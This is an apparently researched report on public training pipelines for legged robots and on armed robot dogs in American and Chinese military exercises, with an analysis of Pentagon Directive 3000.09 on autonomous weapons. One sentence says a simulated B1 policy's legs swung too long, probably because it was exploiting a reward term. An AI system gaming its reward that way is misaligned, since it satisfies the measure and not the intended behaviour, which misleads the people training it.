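Robots need to be introduced to difficult terrain gradually, so legged_gym trains them on eight-metre squares with slopes, rough patches, obstacles and stairs at different levels of difficulty. A robot that walks off its square moves up a level, and one that covers less than half the commanded distance moves down. Across the levels, steps grow from 5 cm to 20 cm and slopes from flat to 25 degrees. Robots that complete the top level return to a random one so that they don't lose the ability to walk on easier ground.

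Training also requires a realistic model of the motors. The springs in the ANYmal's legs make its torque hard to predict from the formula alone, so Rudin and colleagues used a small neural network to predict it from the joint commands.

Rudin and colleagues then copied the policy to an ANYmal C without any further training. The robot climbed and descended stairs and handled obstacles, but they limited it to 0.6 m/s because errors in the lidar map made it less reliable at higher speeds. In simulation, it had managed 20 cm steps almost every time at 0.75 m/s. The paper shows the real tests in pictures and video but doesn't count successes and failures, so it shows that a policy trained in 20 minutes can work on a real robot, but little about how often. The researchers wanted to show how quick training could be and said that other techniques would give a sturdier policy.

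### What replaced legged_gym

According to leggedrobotics' *legged_gym*, the project's maintainers have moved its simulated environments to Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's newer framework, and have made only limited updates to the original since January 2024. NVIDIA no longer supports the simulator that the original runs on, though developers can still download it from the company's *Isaac Gym* page. Some laboratories still use it, including a team in Los Angeles that trained with it in a paper of October 2026.

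Isaac Lab is a much bigger project than legged_gym. The paper *Isaac Lab* (2025) credits dozens of NVIDIA employees for work on physics, remote control and other parts, while the legged_gym paper has four authors. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* project page lists models of robot arms, robot dogs and humanoids, along with simulated cameras, lidar and contact sensors.

Isaac Lab is also more open than legged_gym. Anyone could read and change legged_gym's own code, but the physics engine it relied on was closed, as Zakka and colleagues note, and researchers couldn't adapt it to unusual tasks. NVIDIA has since released the source code of Isaac Sim, the simulator that Isaac Lab runs on.

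A rival family of tools uses MuJoCo, an open-source physics engine that Google DeepMind maintains. MuJoCo Playground includes simulated versions of the Go1 and of Boston Dynamics' Spot. Zakka and colleagues used Playground to train a Go1 policy on flat ground with a restricted range of speeds, which took five minutes on two RTX 4090 gaming cards. They then continued training on rough terrain with a wider range of speeds. They tested the policy on a physical robot on grass and concrete, where it recovered from a kick while travelling at about 2 m/s. They also trained policies for a handstand, standing on the hind legs and getting up after a fall, all of which worked on the robot without further training.

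mujocolab's *mjlab*, a newer project, combines MuJoCo's physics with Isaac Lab's way of organising a task. It still needs an NVIDIA card for training, so both families depend to some extent on the same chip maker.

Unitree publishes training code for its own robots on several of these foundations. Its first project, unitree_rl_gym, dates from October 2023 (Unitree, 2023) and supports the Go2 and three versions of its humanoids. Unitree has since published one project built on Isaac Lab and another built on mjlab. The mjlab project also includes the program that runs the finished policy on the robot. So a Go2 owner with low-level access can now get the robot's simulated model, the training code and the deployment code from its manufacturer.

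The licences are permissive. Code in martius-lab's *cassi*, which builds on legged_gym, carries a copyright notice from ETH Zurich and NVIDIA and the three-clause BSD licence, which Isaac Lab and unitree_rl_gym also use. This licence is much like the MIT License on the Mini Cheetah's software, and neither limits military use. The BSD licence adds that users may not use the authors' names to endorse a product.

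### A controller with knobs

Margolis and Agrawal, at MIT, released a trained walking controller for the Go1 and its training code. Ordinary training produces one way of walking, and if that fails on new ground, someone has to change the reward and train again. The MIT policy accepts eight extra inputs that set the gait, including the order in which the feet land, the number of steps per second, the height of the body and how high the feet lift. The reward includes terms for matching those settings, so the policy learns a range of gaits, and the operator can switch between them while the robot walks.

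The researchers trained the controller only on flat ground, to make the test harder. On the real robot, an operator could take it up stairs and kerbs by making it lift its feet higher, and steer it under a bar 22 cm off the ground by lowering its body. In simulation, on platforms up to 16 cm high, the trotting robot stayed up for 88% of the available time, against 83% for a policy trained without the extra inputs. The gain was modest, and the controller was slower at sprinting on flat ground.

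A human pilot still chose the gait, and could see a kerb or a bush that the policy could not detect. The demonstrations therefore show what the robot and its pilot can do together, and a reader who saw only the videos might well credit the network with more than it does.

Military money helped pay for this work, as it did for the Mini Cheetah. Margolis and Agrawal acknowledge DARPA and the US Air Force, and Zakka and colleagues acknowledge the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy.

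### A public pipeline against the stock controller

In July 2026, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, at the University of Louisville, reported a test of a policy trained in Isaac Lab against the controller that Unitree installs in the Go1, which works from equations of motion. This comparison matters more to a buyer than one between two trained policies, which is what most papers report. Training the policy took about three hours on one RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020.

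The researchers sent each controller speed commands that rose and fell smoothly for 35 seconds. Both followed the commands with a small delay, and the researchers judged the results similar. With their own policy, the robot reached 2.0 m/s and turned at 1.8 radians per second. It also walked over gravel and sand, and stumbled but stayed up after three increasingly hard kicks.

The researchers conclude that their policy matches or outperforms Unitree's controller. It does seem to match it for ordinary walking, though they show plots and no average errors. The claim that it outperforms Unitree's needs more evidence. When the stock controller's feet slipped under fast, sharply changing commands, the researchers reduced its top speeds, so the test conditions weren't quite the same for both controllers. They also used only the Go1's default gait, although the robot has a separate one for running.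 And they published kick data only for their own policy, so readers can't tell whether it recovers better than Unitree's.

The Go1 also dates from 2021. The result suggests that two researchers with a gaming graphics card could match a five-year-old product, at least on easy ground. It doesn't show that they could improve on the controllers in current models.

### One policy for many bodies

Rudin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of several robots, using nearly the same settings. An older ANYmal and an ANYmal carrying an arm, which added about 20% to its weight, needed no changes to the reward. Unitree's much lighter A1 needed softer motors, smaller torque penalties and a different standing pose. The two-legged Cassie needed an extra reward for standing on one foot. Only the ANYmal C walked outside the simulator.

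Training a single policy for many robots is harder because the same output has different effects on different bodies. Turning a hip by 0.2 radians moves the foot about 6 cm if the leg is 30 cm long, and twice as far if the leg is twice as long. A much heavier robot also needs far more torque to make the same movement. One remedy is to vary the body during training, as engineers already vary friction, so that the policy learns to infer from the robot's recent movements what kind of body it is controlling.

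Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026), in *Around the World*, cite an earlier project, ManyQuadrupeds, as a study of one policy across different robots, but they vary only the feet. They trained one policy for MiNI-Q, a 270 g robot with eight joints, on four simulated foot shapes, without giving it the foot shape as an input. The real robot then walked with four interchangeable feet on four indoor surfaces. It could also walk upside down, and after a drop it resumed walking in 24 of 30 trials. This supports the idea that a policy can work without an input identifying the body it controls, but changing the feet is a much smaller change than changing the robot.

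Porting the training code is more common than sharing a policy. In *walk-these-ways-go2*, the GitHub user Teddy-Liao adapted the MIT controller's code to the Go2 and retrained the controller. Unitree had changed how its software communicates with the motors, so the interface needed rewriting too.

### Training time and cost

The reported times vary a great deal, mostly because the tasks do.

| Source | Robot | Graphics cards | Training time | Test on a real robot |
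|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | ANYmal C | One RTX A6000 | Under 4 minutes (flat), under 20 (rough) | Stairs and obstacles, up to 0.6 m/s |
| Zakka and colleagues | Go1 | Two RTX 4090s | 5 minutes (flat), then more on rough ground | Grass and concrete, about 2 m/s |
| Dowdy and Chagas Vaz | Go1 | One RTX 3090 | About 3 hours | Gravel, sand and slopes, up to 2.0 m/s |
| Flores Alvarez and colleagues | MiNI-Q | One RTX 4090 | About 8 hours | Four indoor surfaces |

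All of these runs fit on one workstation. But the times cover only the final run, not the discarded policies or the weeks people spent on rewards, motor measurements and repairs. Zakka and colleagues give a rare hint of the total time. They were an experienced team writing their own tools, and they put policies on six kinds of robot, including arms and humanoids, in less than eight weeks.

### Where the pipelines fail

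Motors cause much of the trouble in moving a policy from simulation to a real robot. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz had serious difficulty getting a policy to work on the Go1 until they recorded the joints of a real one as it moved and trained a small network to predict the motor torques. Margolis and Agrawal did much the same and also measured a delay of about 20 milliseconds between command and movement, which they added to the simulation. At 3 m/s the robot travels 6 cm in that time. Someone who has the code but no robot can't make these measurements and has to rely on another laboratory's figures for what may be a slightly different machine.

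Contact with the ground is another weak point, because simulators only approximate it. Liu and colleagues ran one policy for Unitree's B1, with an arm on its back, in both Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. With the arm held low, the robot twitched from side to side in Isaac Gym, and its average error in turning rate was nearly twice as large as in MuJoCo. In MuJoCo, its feet slid while it was standing still. The real robot's behavior didn't exactly match either simulation. It walked best with the arm at middle height, shook when the arm was high and slowed down when it was low, although the operator never drove it faster than 0.4 m/s.

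Policies fail on terrain unlike anything in their training. Thick bushes are difficult to simulate because they bend against the robot's whole body. They also look like a wall in depth-camera images, so a robot may try to climb them. The robot running the MIT controller got through because its operator recognised the bush and chose a suitable gait.

Most public results come from small robots such as the Go1. Robots that carry heavy payloads are harder to train because they have more inertia and hit the ground with more force. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, trained a policy for the heavier B1 that sets joint torques directly. Training took 16 hours on an RTX 3090, more than five times as long as for their Go1 policy. The B1 policy reached 3.5 m/s and climbed stairs, but only in simulation. Even there, the legs swung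 for too long at low speeds, probably because the policy was exploiting the reward for keeping its feet in the air.

Missing deployment code can stop a project even after training succeeds. Liu and colleagues complained in December 2025 that most public projects for robot dogs with arms left out the software that runs the trained policy on the robot. They had written their own for the B1, with safety checks and a substitute for the foot sensors it lacks, but had not yet published it. Unitree's newer releases provide deployment code for the smaller Go2.

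**Low-level access** is the one obstacle that better code can't remove. Margolis and Agrawal used the EDU version of the Go1 because their policy has to send a target to every joint 50 times a second, which Unitree's low-level software allows. Anyone can download the simulated Spot in MuJoCo Playground and train it to walk, but running the policy on a real Spot requires a separate licence from Boston Dynamics for joint-level control.

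## Armed robot dogs in the American military

The American military has used unarmed robot dogs to guard bases since at least 2021. Armed ones have appeared at trade shows and in tests, but there is no public evidence that an American unit has used one in combat. That may change soon, because special operations troops are due to try out 14 of them.

| Date | Robot | Event | Status | Who fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
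| By 2021 | Vision 60 | Patrols at Tyndall Air Force Base | Operational use | Nobody (unarmed) |
| October 2021 | Vision 60 | Rifle version at an Army conference | Trade-show display | A person, according to the maker |
| July 2023 | Vision 60 | Army shows the robot to lawmakers and discusses its rifle experiments | Display and tests | Not stated |
| September 2023 | Unitree Go2 | Army gets a waiver to buy two | Purchase unconfirmed | No weapon reported |
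| September 2023 | Unitree Go1 | Marine exercise with a rocket launcher | Test | A person, remotely |
| 2024 | Vision 60 | Marine special operations trials with rifles | Test | Not stated |
| Summer 2024 | Vision 60 | Counter-drone exercise at Fort Drum | Test | People with tablets, it appears |
| September 2024 | Vision 60 | Firing at ground targets in Saudi Arabia | Test | Not stated |
| 2026 | CODiAQ | 14 robots for special operations troops | Purchase for evaluation | One person with a handheld controller |

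### Base patrols and a rifle on display

By 2021 Ghost Robotics' robots were guarding Tyndall, an Air Force base in Florida, according to Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog* (2021). They carry cameras and other sensors along the perimeter. The company said the Vision 60's autonomy is limited to avoiding obstacles and following a route of preset waypoints. A person still has to look at what the robot finds and decide what to do.

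In October 2021 Ghost Robotics, which did not join the 2022 pledge against arming robots, displayed a Vision 60 with a rifle at the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army in Washington. SWORD International, a Nevada gunmaker, built the weapon. Ghost Robotics advertised precise fire at more than 3,900 feet (about 1.2 km), though this was not a test result. It also said that a person had to operate both the robot and the gun. Popular Science pointed out that this makes the radio link a weakness, since an enemy could jam it or feed the robot false information.

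### The Army's rifle and the Marines' rocket launcher

The Army was soon experimenting too. In July 2023 it showed lawmakers a Vision 60 that it called Lone Wolf, as Roaten reported in *US Army experimenting with weaponised Q-UGV for infantry* (2023). The Army had already tried an older carbine on the robot, and an official, Bhavanjot Singh, said it was exploring whether the robot could carry its new infantry rifle. Singh described the robot as a "battle buddy" for soldiers on foot.

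The Army's waiver to buy two Unitree Go2s came two months later. It was an exception to the laws that make federal agencies favour American goods. The procurement records described the robots as crucial tools, according to Martina, who reported no plan to arm them.

Later that month, US Marines mounted a remotely fired rocket launcher on a Go1 during an exercise. The Go1 is a cheap commercial robot, and MIT researchers had already published a walking controller for it. If public code had helped an American unit arm a robot dog, one would expect to see it in this exercise.

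Open-source locomotion controllers probably didn't help the Marines arm their robot dog. Nobody has said publicly which walking software it ran, but the stock controller is the most likely, since firing a rocket by remote control doesn't require an unusual gait. The Marines did need the robot itself, and they used a Unitree Go1 in the exercise even though Unitree had signed the 2022 pledge.

### Special operations, Fort Drum and Saudi Arabia

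By the summer of 2024 the Marines' special operations command was evaluating Vision 60s armed with rifles, according to *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones* in The War Zone. White reported in *US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs* that US Special Operations Command was also looking at a grenade launcher called Havoc and a shotgun called Chaos for robot dogs. A defence source told him that the Marines were leading this work, and that armed robots with wheels or tracks seemed to be "on a back burner".

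The Army put a gun turret on a Vision 60 and took it to Operation Hard Kill, a counter-drone exercise at Fort Drum in New York. An Army video appears to show people controlling the gun with tablets. The turret bore the logo of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which often builds prototypes for the military. The War Zone couldn't tell whether other sensors, such as a radar, could point the gun at an approaching drone, but said some automatic targeting would be very useful against drones.

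In September 2024 the Army tested what looked like the same turret against several static ground targets at a range in Saudi Arabia. *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (Military.com, 2024) first described this as another counter-drone test, and much of the article still reads that way, but US Army Central, the headquarters for the region, later clarified that it had not tested the robot against drones. Static targets are much easier to hit than a small drone in flight, so the Saudi test is not evidence that the turret can shoot down drones, the task it was sent to Fort Drum for.

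Reporters called the turret "AI-enabled" both times. The software can supposedly identify, track and engage airborne threats more accurately than a soldier with an ordinary rifle. The Army has not said how much of this capability it used in either test, or whether a person approved each shot. When asked about an earlier rifle project, the Army's weapons developers had warned Military.com that such demonstrations don't necessarily lead to formal programmes.

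### Why put a weapon on legs?

The main argument for armed robot dogs is access. Singh said the robot's "unique capability" was crossing terrain that wheeled vehicles may not be able to cross. The Army's other robotic combat vehicles are larger and suit different formations, while a robot dog can climb stairs with a squad. It can also enter a space that a soldier can't reach, and find a better firing position while its operator stays behind cover. Popular Science suggested that even a robot that never hits anything could be useful if the enemy wastes ammunition on it while soldiers move.

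This last use only makes sense if the army can afford to lose the robot. Singh hoped that costs would fall far enough for commanders to risk robots in place of soldiers, but at more than $165,000 without a weapon, the Vision 60 is still too expensive for that. Unitree's Go2 starts at about a hundredth of that price, but the Pentagon lists Unitree as a Chinese military company, which limits the American military's future use of its technology.

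It is also unclear how accurately armed robot dogs can shoot. The robot's body sways as it walks, and recoil pushes against it while it is trying to stay upright. Good targeting software can correct for some of this, but there is little public evidence on accuracy. US Army Central did not say how often the gun in Saudi Arabia hit its targets, or from how far away.

Legs also have drawbacks that matter more in the field than in a factory. Robot dogs move at roughly half the speed of wheeled robots, and their batteries last for hours, while patrols can last for days. Their motors and footsteps make noise, which is harmless along a base fence but could give away an ambush. They could still be used in a short raid on a building, where stairs are common and distances are small, which may be why special operations units have shown the most interest.

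If jamming cuts the radio link to any remote-controlled weapon, the operator can no longer steer or fire it. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the link as the critical weakness shared by today's unmanned systems and argues for software that can find and strike targets without it. Improvements in enemy jamming therefore give the military a stronger reason to let the robot choose its own targets.

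### CODiAQ

The most advanced American project is CODiAQ (Controller-Operated Direct-Action Quadruped). Skyborne Technologies (2025), an Australian-American company that makes weapons and targeting software for unmanned systems, announced the robot in October 2025. The project received money from the Pentagon office that oversees special operations. The robot's weapon modules are a 40 mm grenade launcher and a 12-gauge shotgun. They share the names Havoc and Chaos with the weapons that Special Operations Command had been considering, so CODiAQ very likely grew out of that effort.

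The contract is worth $6.5 million, according to the company announcement in HeliOps' *Skyborne achieves DoW safety for safety milestone for armed quadruped* (2026). It covers 14 robots, 28 weapon modules, training for operators and mechanics, and two years of support. That comes to about $464,000 per robot. If each one is a Vision 60 at $165,000, the robots themselves account for about $2.3 million, a little over a third of the total. Most of the money would pay for the weapons, the targeting system and the support.

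In May 2026 Skyborne announced that CODiAQ had received a limited safety release after government tests at Aberdeen Proving Ground, an Army test site in Maryland. A safety release means the Army considers a system safe enough for troops to try under set conditions. It allows CODiAQ to move on to operational tests and what Skyborne calls "combat evaluations", which are meant to determine whether the robot is useful in combat. Several units within Special Operations Command and one foreign ally had asked for these evaluations.

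Michael Trexler, the government's programme manager, said in the announcement that tactical operators would receive the robots and live-fire training in October 2026. Neither Skyborne nor the Pentagon appears to have publicly confirmed that this happened.

Nearly everything known about the contract comes from the seller. robotics.press' *Skyborne Technologies* (2026), an automatically generated company profile, found no independent official confirmation. It also mistakenly treated the announcement's use of the name "Department of War" as a warning sign. An executive order made this a secondary name for the Department of Defense in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The announcement also quotes a named official who could easily have disowned it. The contract is probably real, but the claims about the robot's performance are best read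 as advertising.

One person operates CODiAQ with a handheld controller. Its software detects possible targets and helps with aiming, by day and by night. Skyborne Technologies says that the robot "operates autonomously" so that the operator can concentrate on the mission. In context this most likely refers to walking and navigation, but the company doesn't explicitly say whether the operator has to approve every target. Approval matters more because the company advertises the robot's ability to engage several targets quickly.

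The robotics.press profile identifies the robot under Skyborne's system as a Vision 60. If so, it probably walks using Ghost Robotics' stock controller, since Skyborne specialises in weapons and targeting. There is no sign that Skyborne used a public training pipeline, and it had little reason to, because it could buy a robot that already climbs stairs and focus on the parts that Ghost Robotics doesn't supply.

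### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies only to armed systems, so it does not cover the unarmed robots that patrol Tyndall, no matter how much of the route they walk by themselves.

For armed robots, the directive turns on who selects the target. It matters much less who pulls the trigger.

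| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous ("in the loop") | An operator | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous ("on the loop") | The software, while an operator can step in and stop it | Required, except for some defensive uses against objects |
| Autonomous without supervision ("out of the loop") | The software | Required, except for non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming |

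A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find and track possible targets, rank them for the operator and even time the shot, provided that the operator chooses the particular target or group. For example, a robot is semi-autonomous if an operator marks one man on the screen and the robot keeps its gun on him and fires when its aim is good. If the operator instead sends the robot into a building to shoot anyone with a rifle, the weapon is autonomous, because the operator has specified only a general class of targets and the software picks the individuals.

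CODiAQ is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if its operator selects each target. If a software update let it select and attack targets by itself, the directive would treat the updated version as a new autonomous weapon and require approval, even if the hardware stayed the same.

That approval comes in two rounds. Before formal development, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for the risk to people who aren't targets, and keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. Before fielding, the vice chairman and two under secretaries look at the test results, the operators' training and a completed legal review. The deputy secretary can waive both rounds if the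 military need is urgent, though a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when that happens.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, but the directive still requires a legal review, realistic testing, trained operators and controls that people can easily understand.

A supervised weapon may select and attack objects without senior review if it is defending a base with people on it, a crewed vehicle or a deployed unmanned vehicle. A robot dog that shot down drones attacking a base, or attacking the robot itself, could therefore be exempt from review. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a robot dog protecting a foot patrol, and it would not cover one that selected human targets.

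The term "fielding" is also open to interpretation. The directive defines it as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to "testing, exercises, or experiments". CODiAQ's combat evaluations could count as either, because a unit that takes the robot on a real mission to see how well it works is both testing it and using it operationally.

Outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials don't discuss which weapons have gone through the senior review. Congress has since asked for annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

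### Human judgment and the 2026 revision

All these weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, that judgment can lie in deciding where, when and how to use the weapon, and the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. A human therefore doesn't have to approve every shot, though people often read the requirement that way. An article in War on the Rocks, by people who worked on the 2023 revision, describes as myths the claims that the directive requires a human in the loop and that it bans autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) found that the revision clarified the process without adding major new limits.

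The Pentagon has itself encouraged the misunderstanding. In mid-2026 an official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may describe how the military has behaved so far, but the 2023 text doesn't require it. The directive would allow a commander to let an armed robot dog select its own targets, though only with senior approval or a waiver.

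The policy is also changing. A Pentagon memo of January 2026 on speeding up the use of AI apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement as part of the directive. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest one public.

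Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that the Pentagon would rush the update, and that taking people out of these decisions would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned about the update because he expected the military to insist on weapons that work reliably. But he thought Congress should write the human role into law. A Senate defence bill would have done part of this by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the bill didn't define either.

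## Armed robot dogs in Chinese army exercises

The Chinese army, formally the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has been showing armed robot dogs on television since 2024. The first were converted Unitree products. Since 2025 the army has mostly shown "robot wolves", which a state-owned arms maker designed for combat. All of the footage comes from exercises and demonstrations, and state media, the army or companies with a commercial interest released nearly all of it.

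| Date | Robot | Event | Kind of source | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Modified B1 with a rifle | Drill with Cambodia | State television | Unitree |
| April 2025 | Go2 with a rifle | Training ground | Army video | Unitree (logo visible) |
| July 2025 | Robot wolves with rifles | 76th Group Army drill | State television | Probably Norinco |
| October 2025 | Armed robot wolves | Mock beach landing | State television | Not Unitree, probably Norinco |
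| June 2026 | Armed robot wolves | Drill with Mongolia | State media and defence ministry | Not named |
| October 2026 | Robot dog | Leaving an infantry vehicle | Company video | Not named |
| November 2026 | Robot dog with a rifle | 78th Group Army live fire | Chinese news site | Not named |

### Unitree's robots with rifles

More than 2,000 troops took part in Golden Dragon, China's 2024 drill with Cambodia, according to OODA Loop's *Gun-toting robot dog fetches attention at Chinese military drills*. The state broadcaster CCTV showed two robot dogs there, one weighing about 15 kg and the other about 50 kg. The heavier one carried and fired an automatic rifle. Kharon identified it as Unitree's B1.

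CCTV said the lighter robot could plan a route, avoid obstacles and approach a target by itself. But Majumdar's *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* cites a report in the state-run Global Times that a person controlled it remotely as it scouted the streets of a mock town. Both can be true, since a robot may have an automatic mode that its operator doesn't use in a demonstration. Neither account describes a robot choosing a target and firing by itself.

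Within three weeks, the clip had prompted the House of Representatives to add to its annual defence bill a demand that the Pentagon assess "the threat of rifle-toting robot dogs used by China" (Shane, 2024, *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*). No member objected to the addition.

In April 2025 the army released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". In it, a Go2 runs beside soldiers with a rifle on its back and hits a target, and a close-up shows Unitree's logo. Robot dogs are usually harder to identify. Younten (2026), in *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, lists a Go2 at a supply exercise in Xinjiang in January 2025, but elsewhere in the article describes the robots there as B1-class.

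In July 2025, a vocational college in Chongqing posted pictures of two armed Unitree robots at a military training event, one with a rifle and one that fired a rocket across an athletics field. Kharon found that state media credited students, teachers and a military training team with the work. Nobody has said what walking software the robots used, but there was no obvious need to replace Unitree's. If a vocational college can arm a robot dog with some military help, a lack of public walking code is unlikely to stop others from doing the same.

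### Robot wolves

China North Industries Group (Norinco), the country's biggest maker of land weapons, makes the wolves. Its Automation Research Institute began work on four-legged combat robots in 2020 and displayed the first ones in late 2022, according to the China Daily article *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (Asia News Network, 2026). There are three models, for attack, reconnaissance and supply. Norinco says they carry 25 kg, climb 30 cm steps, reach 15 km/h and run for at least two hours on a battery.

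The army used both robot wolves and Unitree's robots for a while. Younten lists a drill in southern Xinjiang in March 2025 with an armed wolf for combat and a Unitree Go2 for scouting and carrying supplies. Defense Mirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* (2025) dates the wolves' public debut in an exercise to that July, when they joined two infantry companies of the 76th Group Army, so either Younten has misidentified the March robot or the July exercise wasn't the wolves' first public one. In August CCTV called the wolves an upgrade from earlier robot dogs, according to The Star's *Dogs of war* (2025).

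The best-known footage dates from October 2025 and shows a mock beach landing of the kind China would need for an invasion of Taiwan. Martina noted that the robots in it came from a company other than Unitree. Army Recognition's *Chinese Military Tests Armed Robot Dogs and FPV Drones in Amphibious Drill* (2025) describes how defenders on the shore stop the first armoured vehicles and drones attack the defenders' firing positions. Some robots then carry explosives up to the beach obstacles, while others bring ammunition to scattered squads. One robot with a gun accompanies paratroopers inland.

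The drill shows how the army would like a landing to go, but not whether the robots would survive one. Army Recognition calls legged robots slow, noisy, easy to spot with a heat sensor and fragile under fire. The plan depends on drones suppressing the defenders first. If the drones fail, the robots have to cross open sand under machine-gun fire, as soldiers would.

According to Norinco's project manager, a wolf that has locked on to a target sends the information to a human controller and waits for permission to fire. Under the American directive this would probably count as semi-autonomous, because a person approves the particular target. Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *China's War Wolves*, also conclude that the army currently keeps a human in the loop. They write for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that wants much tougher restrictions on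 Chinese robotics and has no reason to understate the robots' autonomy. But the manufacturer's description doesn't bind the army, and a video of a robot firing can't show whether somebody gave permission.

### The drill with Mongolia

Several reports in 2026 described an armed Chinese robot with wheels on its legs at Steppe Partner 2026, a joint drill by China and Mongolia. The drill took place in Inner Mongolia, which is part of China, though those reports placed it in Mongolia. It ran from 30 May to 6 June, according to the defence ministry's statement in 杜, 孙 and colleagues (2026), *中蒙"草原伙伴-2026"陆军联训提升联合遂行任务能力*.

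CGTN's *Chinese troops showcase unmanned systems in joint drills with Mongolia* (2026) confirms that the robot wolves were armed. In a demonstration on 2 June, described in China Youth Daily's *共铸和平利剑* (2026), an infantry squad attacked a trench with drones overhead and wolves in front. The wolves fired to keep the defenders down and drew their fire, which gave the drones a chance to find targets. The two sides used lasers instead of bullets. In the live-fire exercise four days later, drones and wolves covered a team of snipers as it moved into position, according to *中蒙"草原伙伴-2026"陆军联合训练见闻* (杜 and 王, 2026). Mongolian soldiers also tried the wolves' controls, according to Xinhua's *中蒙"草原伙伴-2026"陆军联合训练举行结束仪式* (杜 and 王, 2026), so a person could steer these robots.

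None of these Chinese reports names the maker. TechRadar's *China outs Nvidia-powered AS2-W quad-wheel 'robot wolf'* says it was Unitree's AS2-W, a 25 kg wheeled robot that the company unveiled after the drill. If true, this would be important because it would put a new Unitree product in an armed role two years after the Cambodia footage. But TechRadar cites no photograph or document for the identification, and a sentence later it mentions only "similar robotic platforms". The legged As2 had been on the market since February (Yicai Global, 2026), so an early AS2-W could have been at the drill. Wheels alone don't identify the robot as Unitree's, since Younten cites a Chinese report from April 2026 of an army test in Tibet with a wheel-legged wolf that carried a loudspeaker. The robots at Steppe Partner could just as well have been Norinco's.

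### Out of an infantry vehicle

In October 2026 a video appeared of a robot dog walking out of the troop compartment of an infantry fighting vehicle. Soldiers previously had to carry such robots out, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Шаг к автономной "стае"* (2026), which calls the new behaviour autonomous. The Russian newspaper relied on the American website Gizmodo, which relied on a clip that a company called Kestrel Defense had posted on the Chinese social network Weibo. Kestrel had gone viral before with a video of a drone setting down an armed robot dog on a roof, which Task & Purpose covered in *This video of a drone airdropping an armed robot dog*.

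The clip shows that the robot can walk out of the vehicle, which saves soldiers from lifting it out under fire. An operator could have steered it with a handset, and the stock controller would have handled the step down, so the clip doesn't show that the robot decided to get out or found its own way. Rossiyskaya Gazeta names no army unit, so this may be only a company demonstration.

### How many robots, and how ready

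The Chinese army has not published how many armed robot dogs it owns. Younten argues that they are now standard across all the main army formations facing India. His table has nine entries from September 2024 to April 2026, one of which is a media report about plans. A drill shows that one unit had a robot that day, but not that its sister units have any or that the unit kept the robot afterwards. Younten acknowledges that his sources are state media and army accounts that nobody can independently verify. He also cites research from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, finding that many ordinary Chinese units lack the skills and confidence to use autonomous systems.

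Some of the footage in circulation is fake. Steinwehr (2026), in *Fact check*, found that a viral clip of a dozen humanoid robots at a shooting range was AI-generated. The Chinese army also makes AI-generated videos. Singleton and colleagues reproduce a still from one that advertises robot wolves among the army's forces.

The most recent footage is from November 2026, when a brigade of the 78th Group Army held a live-fire drill with a remote-controlled robot dog, according to china.com's *机器狗扛枪射击太帅了* (2026). Robotic wolves also rehearsed for the air show in Zhuhai, according to CGTN's *China's 'robotic wolves' rehearse ahead of Airshow China* (2026). Карпенко's *Китай представил наземных роботов с 93-мм ракетницами и гранатометами* (2026) describes a four-legged "robot tiger" at the show, armed with rockets and a grenade launcher. A missile-armed Chinese robot dog had already appeared at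 the World Defense Show, according to Servaes (2026). Norinco is also promoting its wolves abroad, so these displays are partly advertising. They are good evidence that Chinese companies can build such machines, but weak evidence of how well the machines fight.

### Whose software makes a wolf walk?

Soldiers who put a rifle on a Go2 already have the controller Unitree supplies with it, but Norinco had to find one for a new robot. The move to army-built robots could therefore make public code more useful to the Chinese military. A simulator, a tested reward function and fixes for common training mistakes all save time for someone starting with a robot that has no controller.

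It is not known whether Norinco used any of this. The company started work in 2020, about a year before the legged_gym paper, and had robots to display by late 2022. Those dates are consistent with Norinco writing its own controller, adapting MIT's released code, or training a policy with a public pipeline. The usual licences would allow military use and wouldn't require Norinco to disclose it publicly. But the company's institute specialises in control systems and weapons automation, and had years to work on the problem. Without public code it would probably have taken longer, but there is no evidence of how much longer.

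With the wolves, the army more likely wanted a supplier it controls and a robot designed together with its weapons and radio than a robot that walks better. Their advertised payload of 25 kg is well below the 40 kg listed for Unitree's B2, which anyone can buy. Norinco says the wolves work at an altitude of 5,000 metres, which matters on the Indian border.

### DeepSeek in the procurement records

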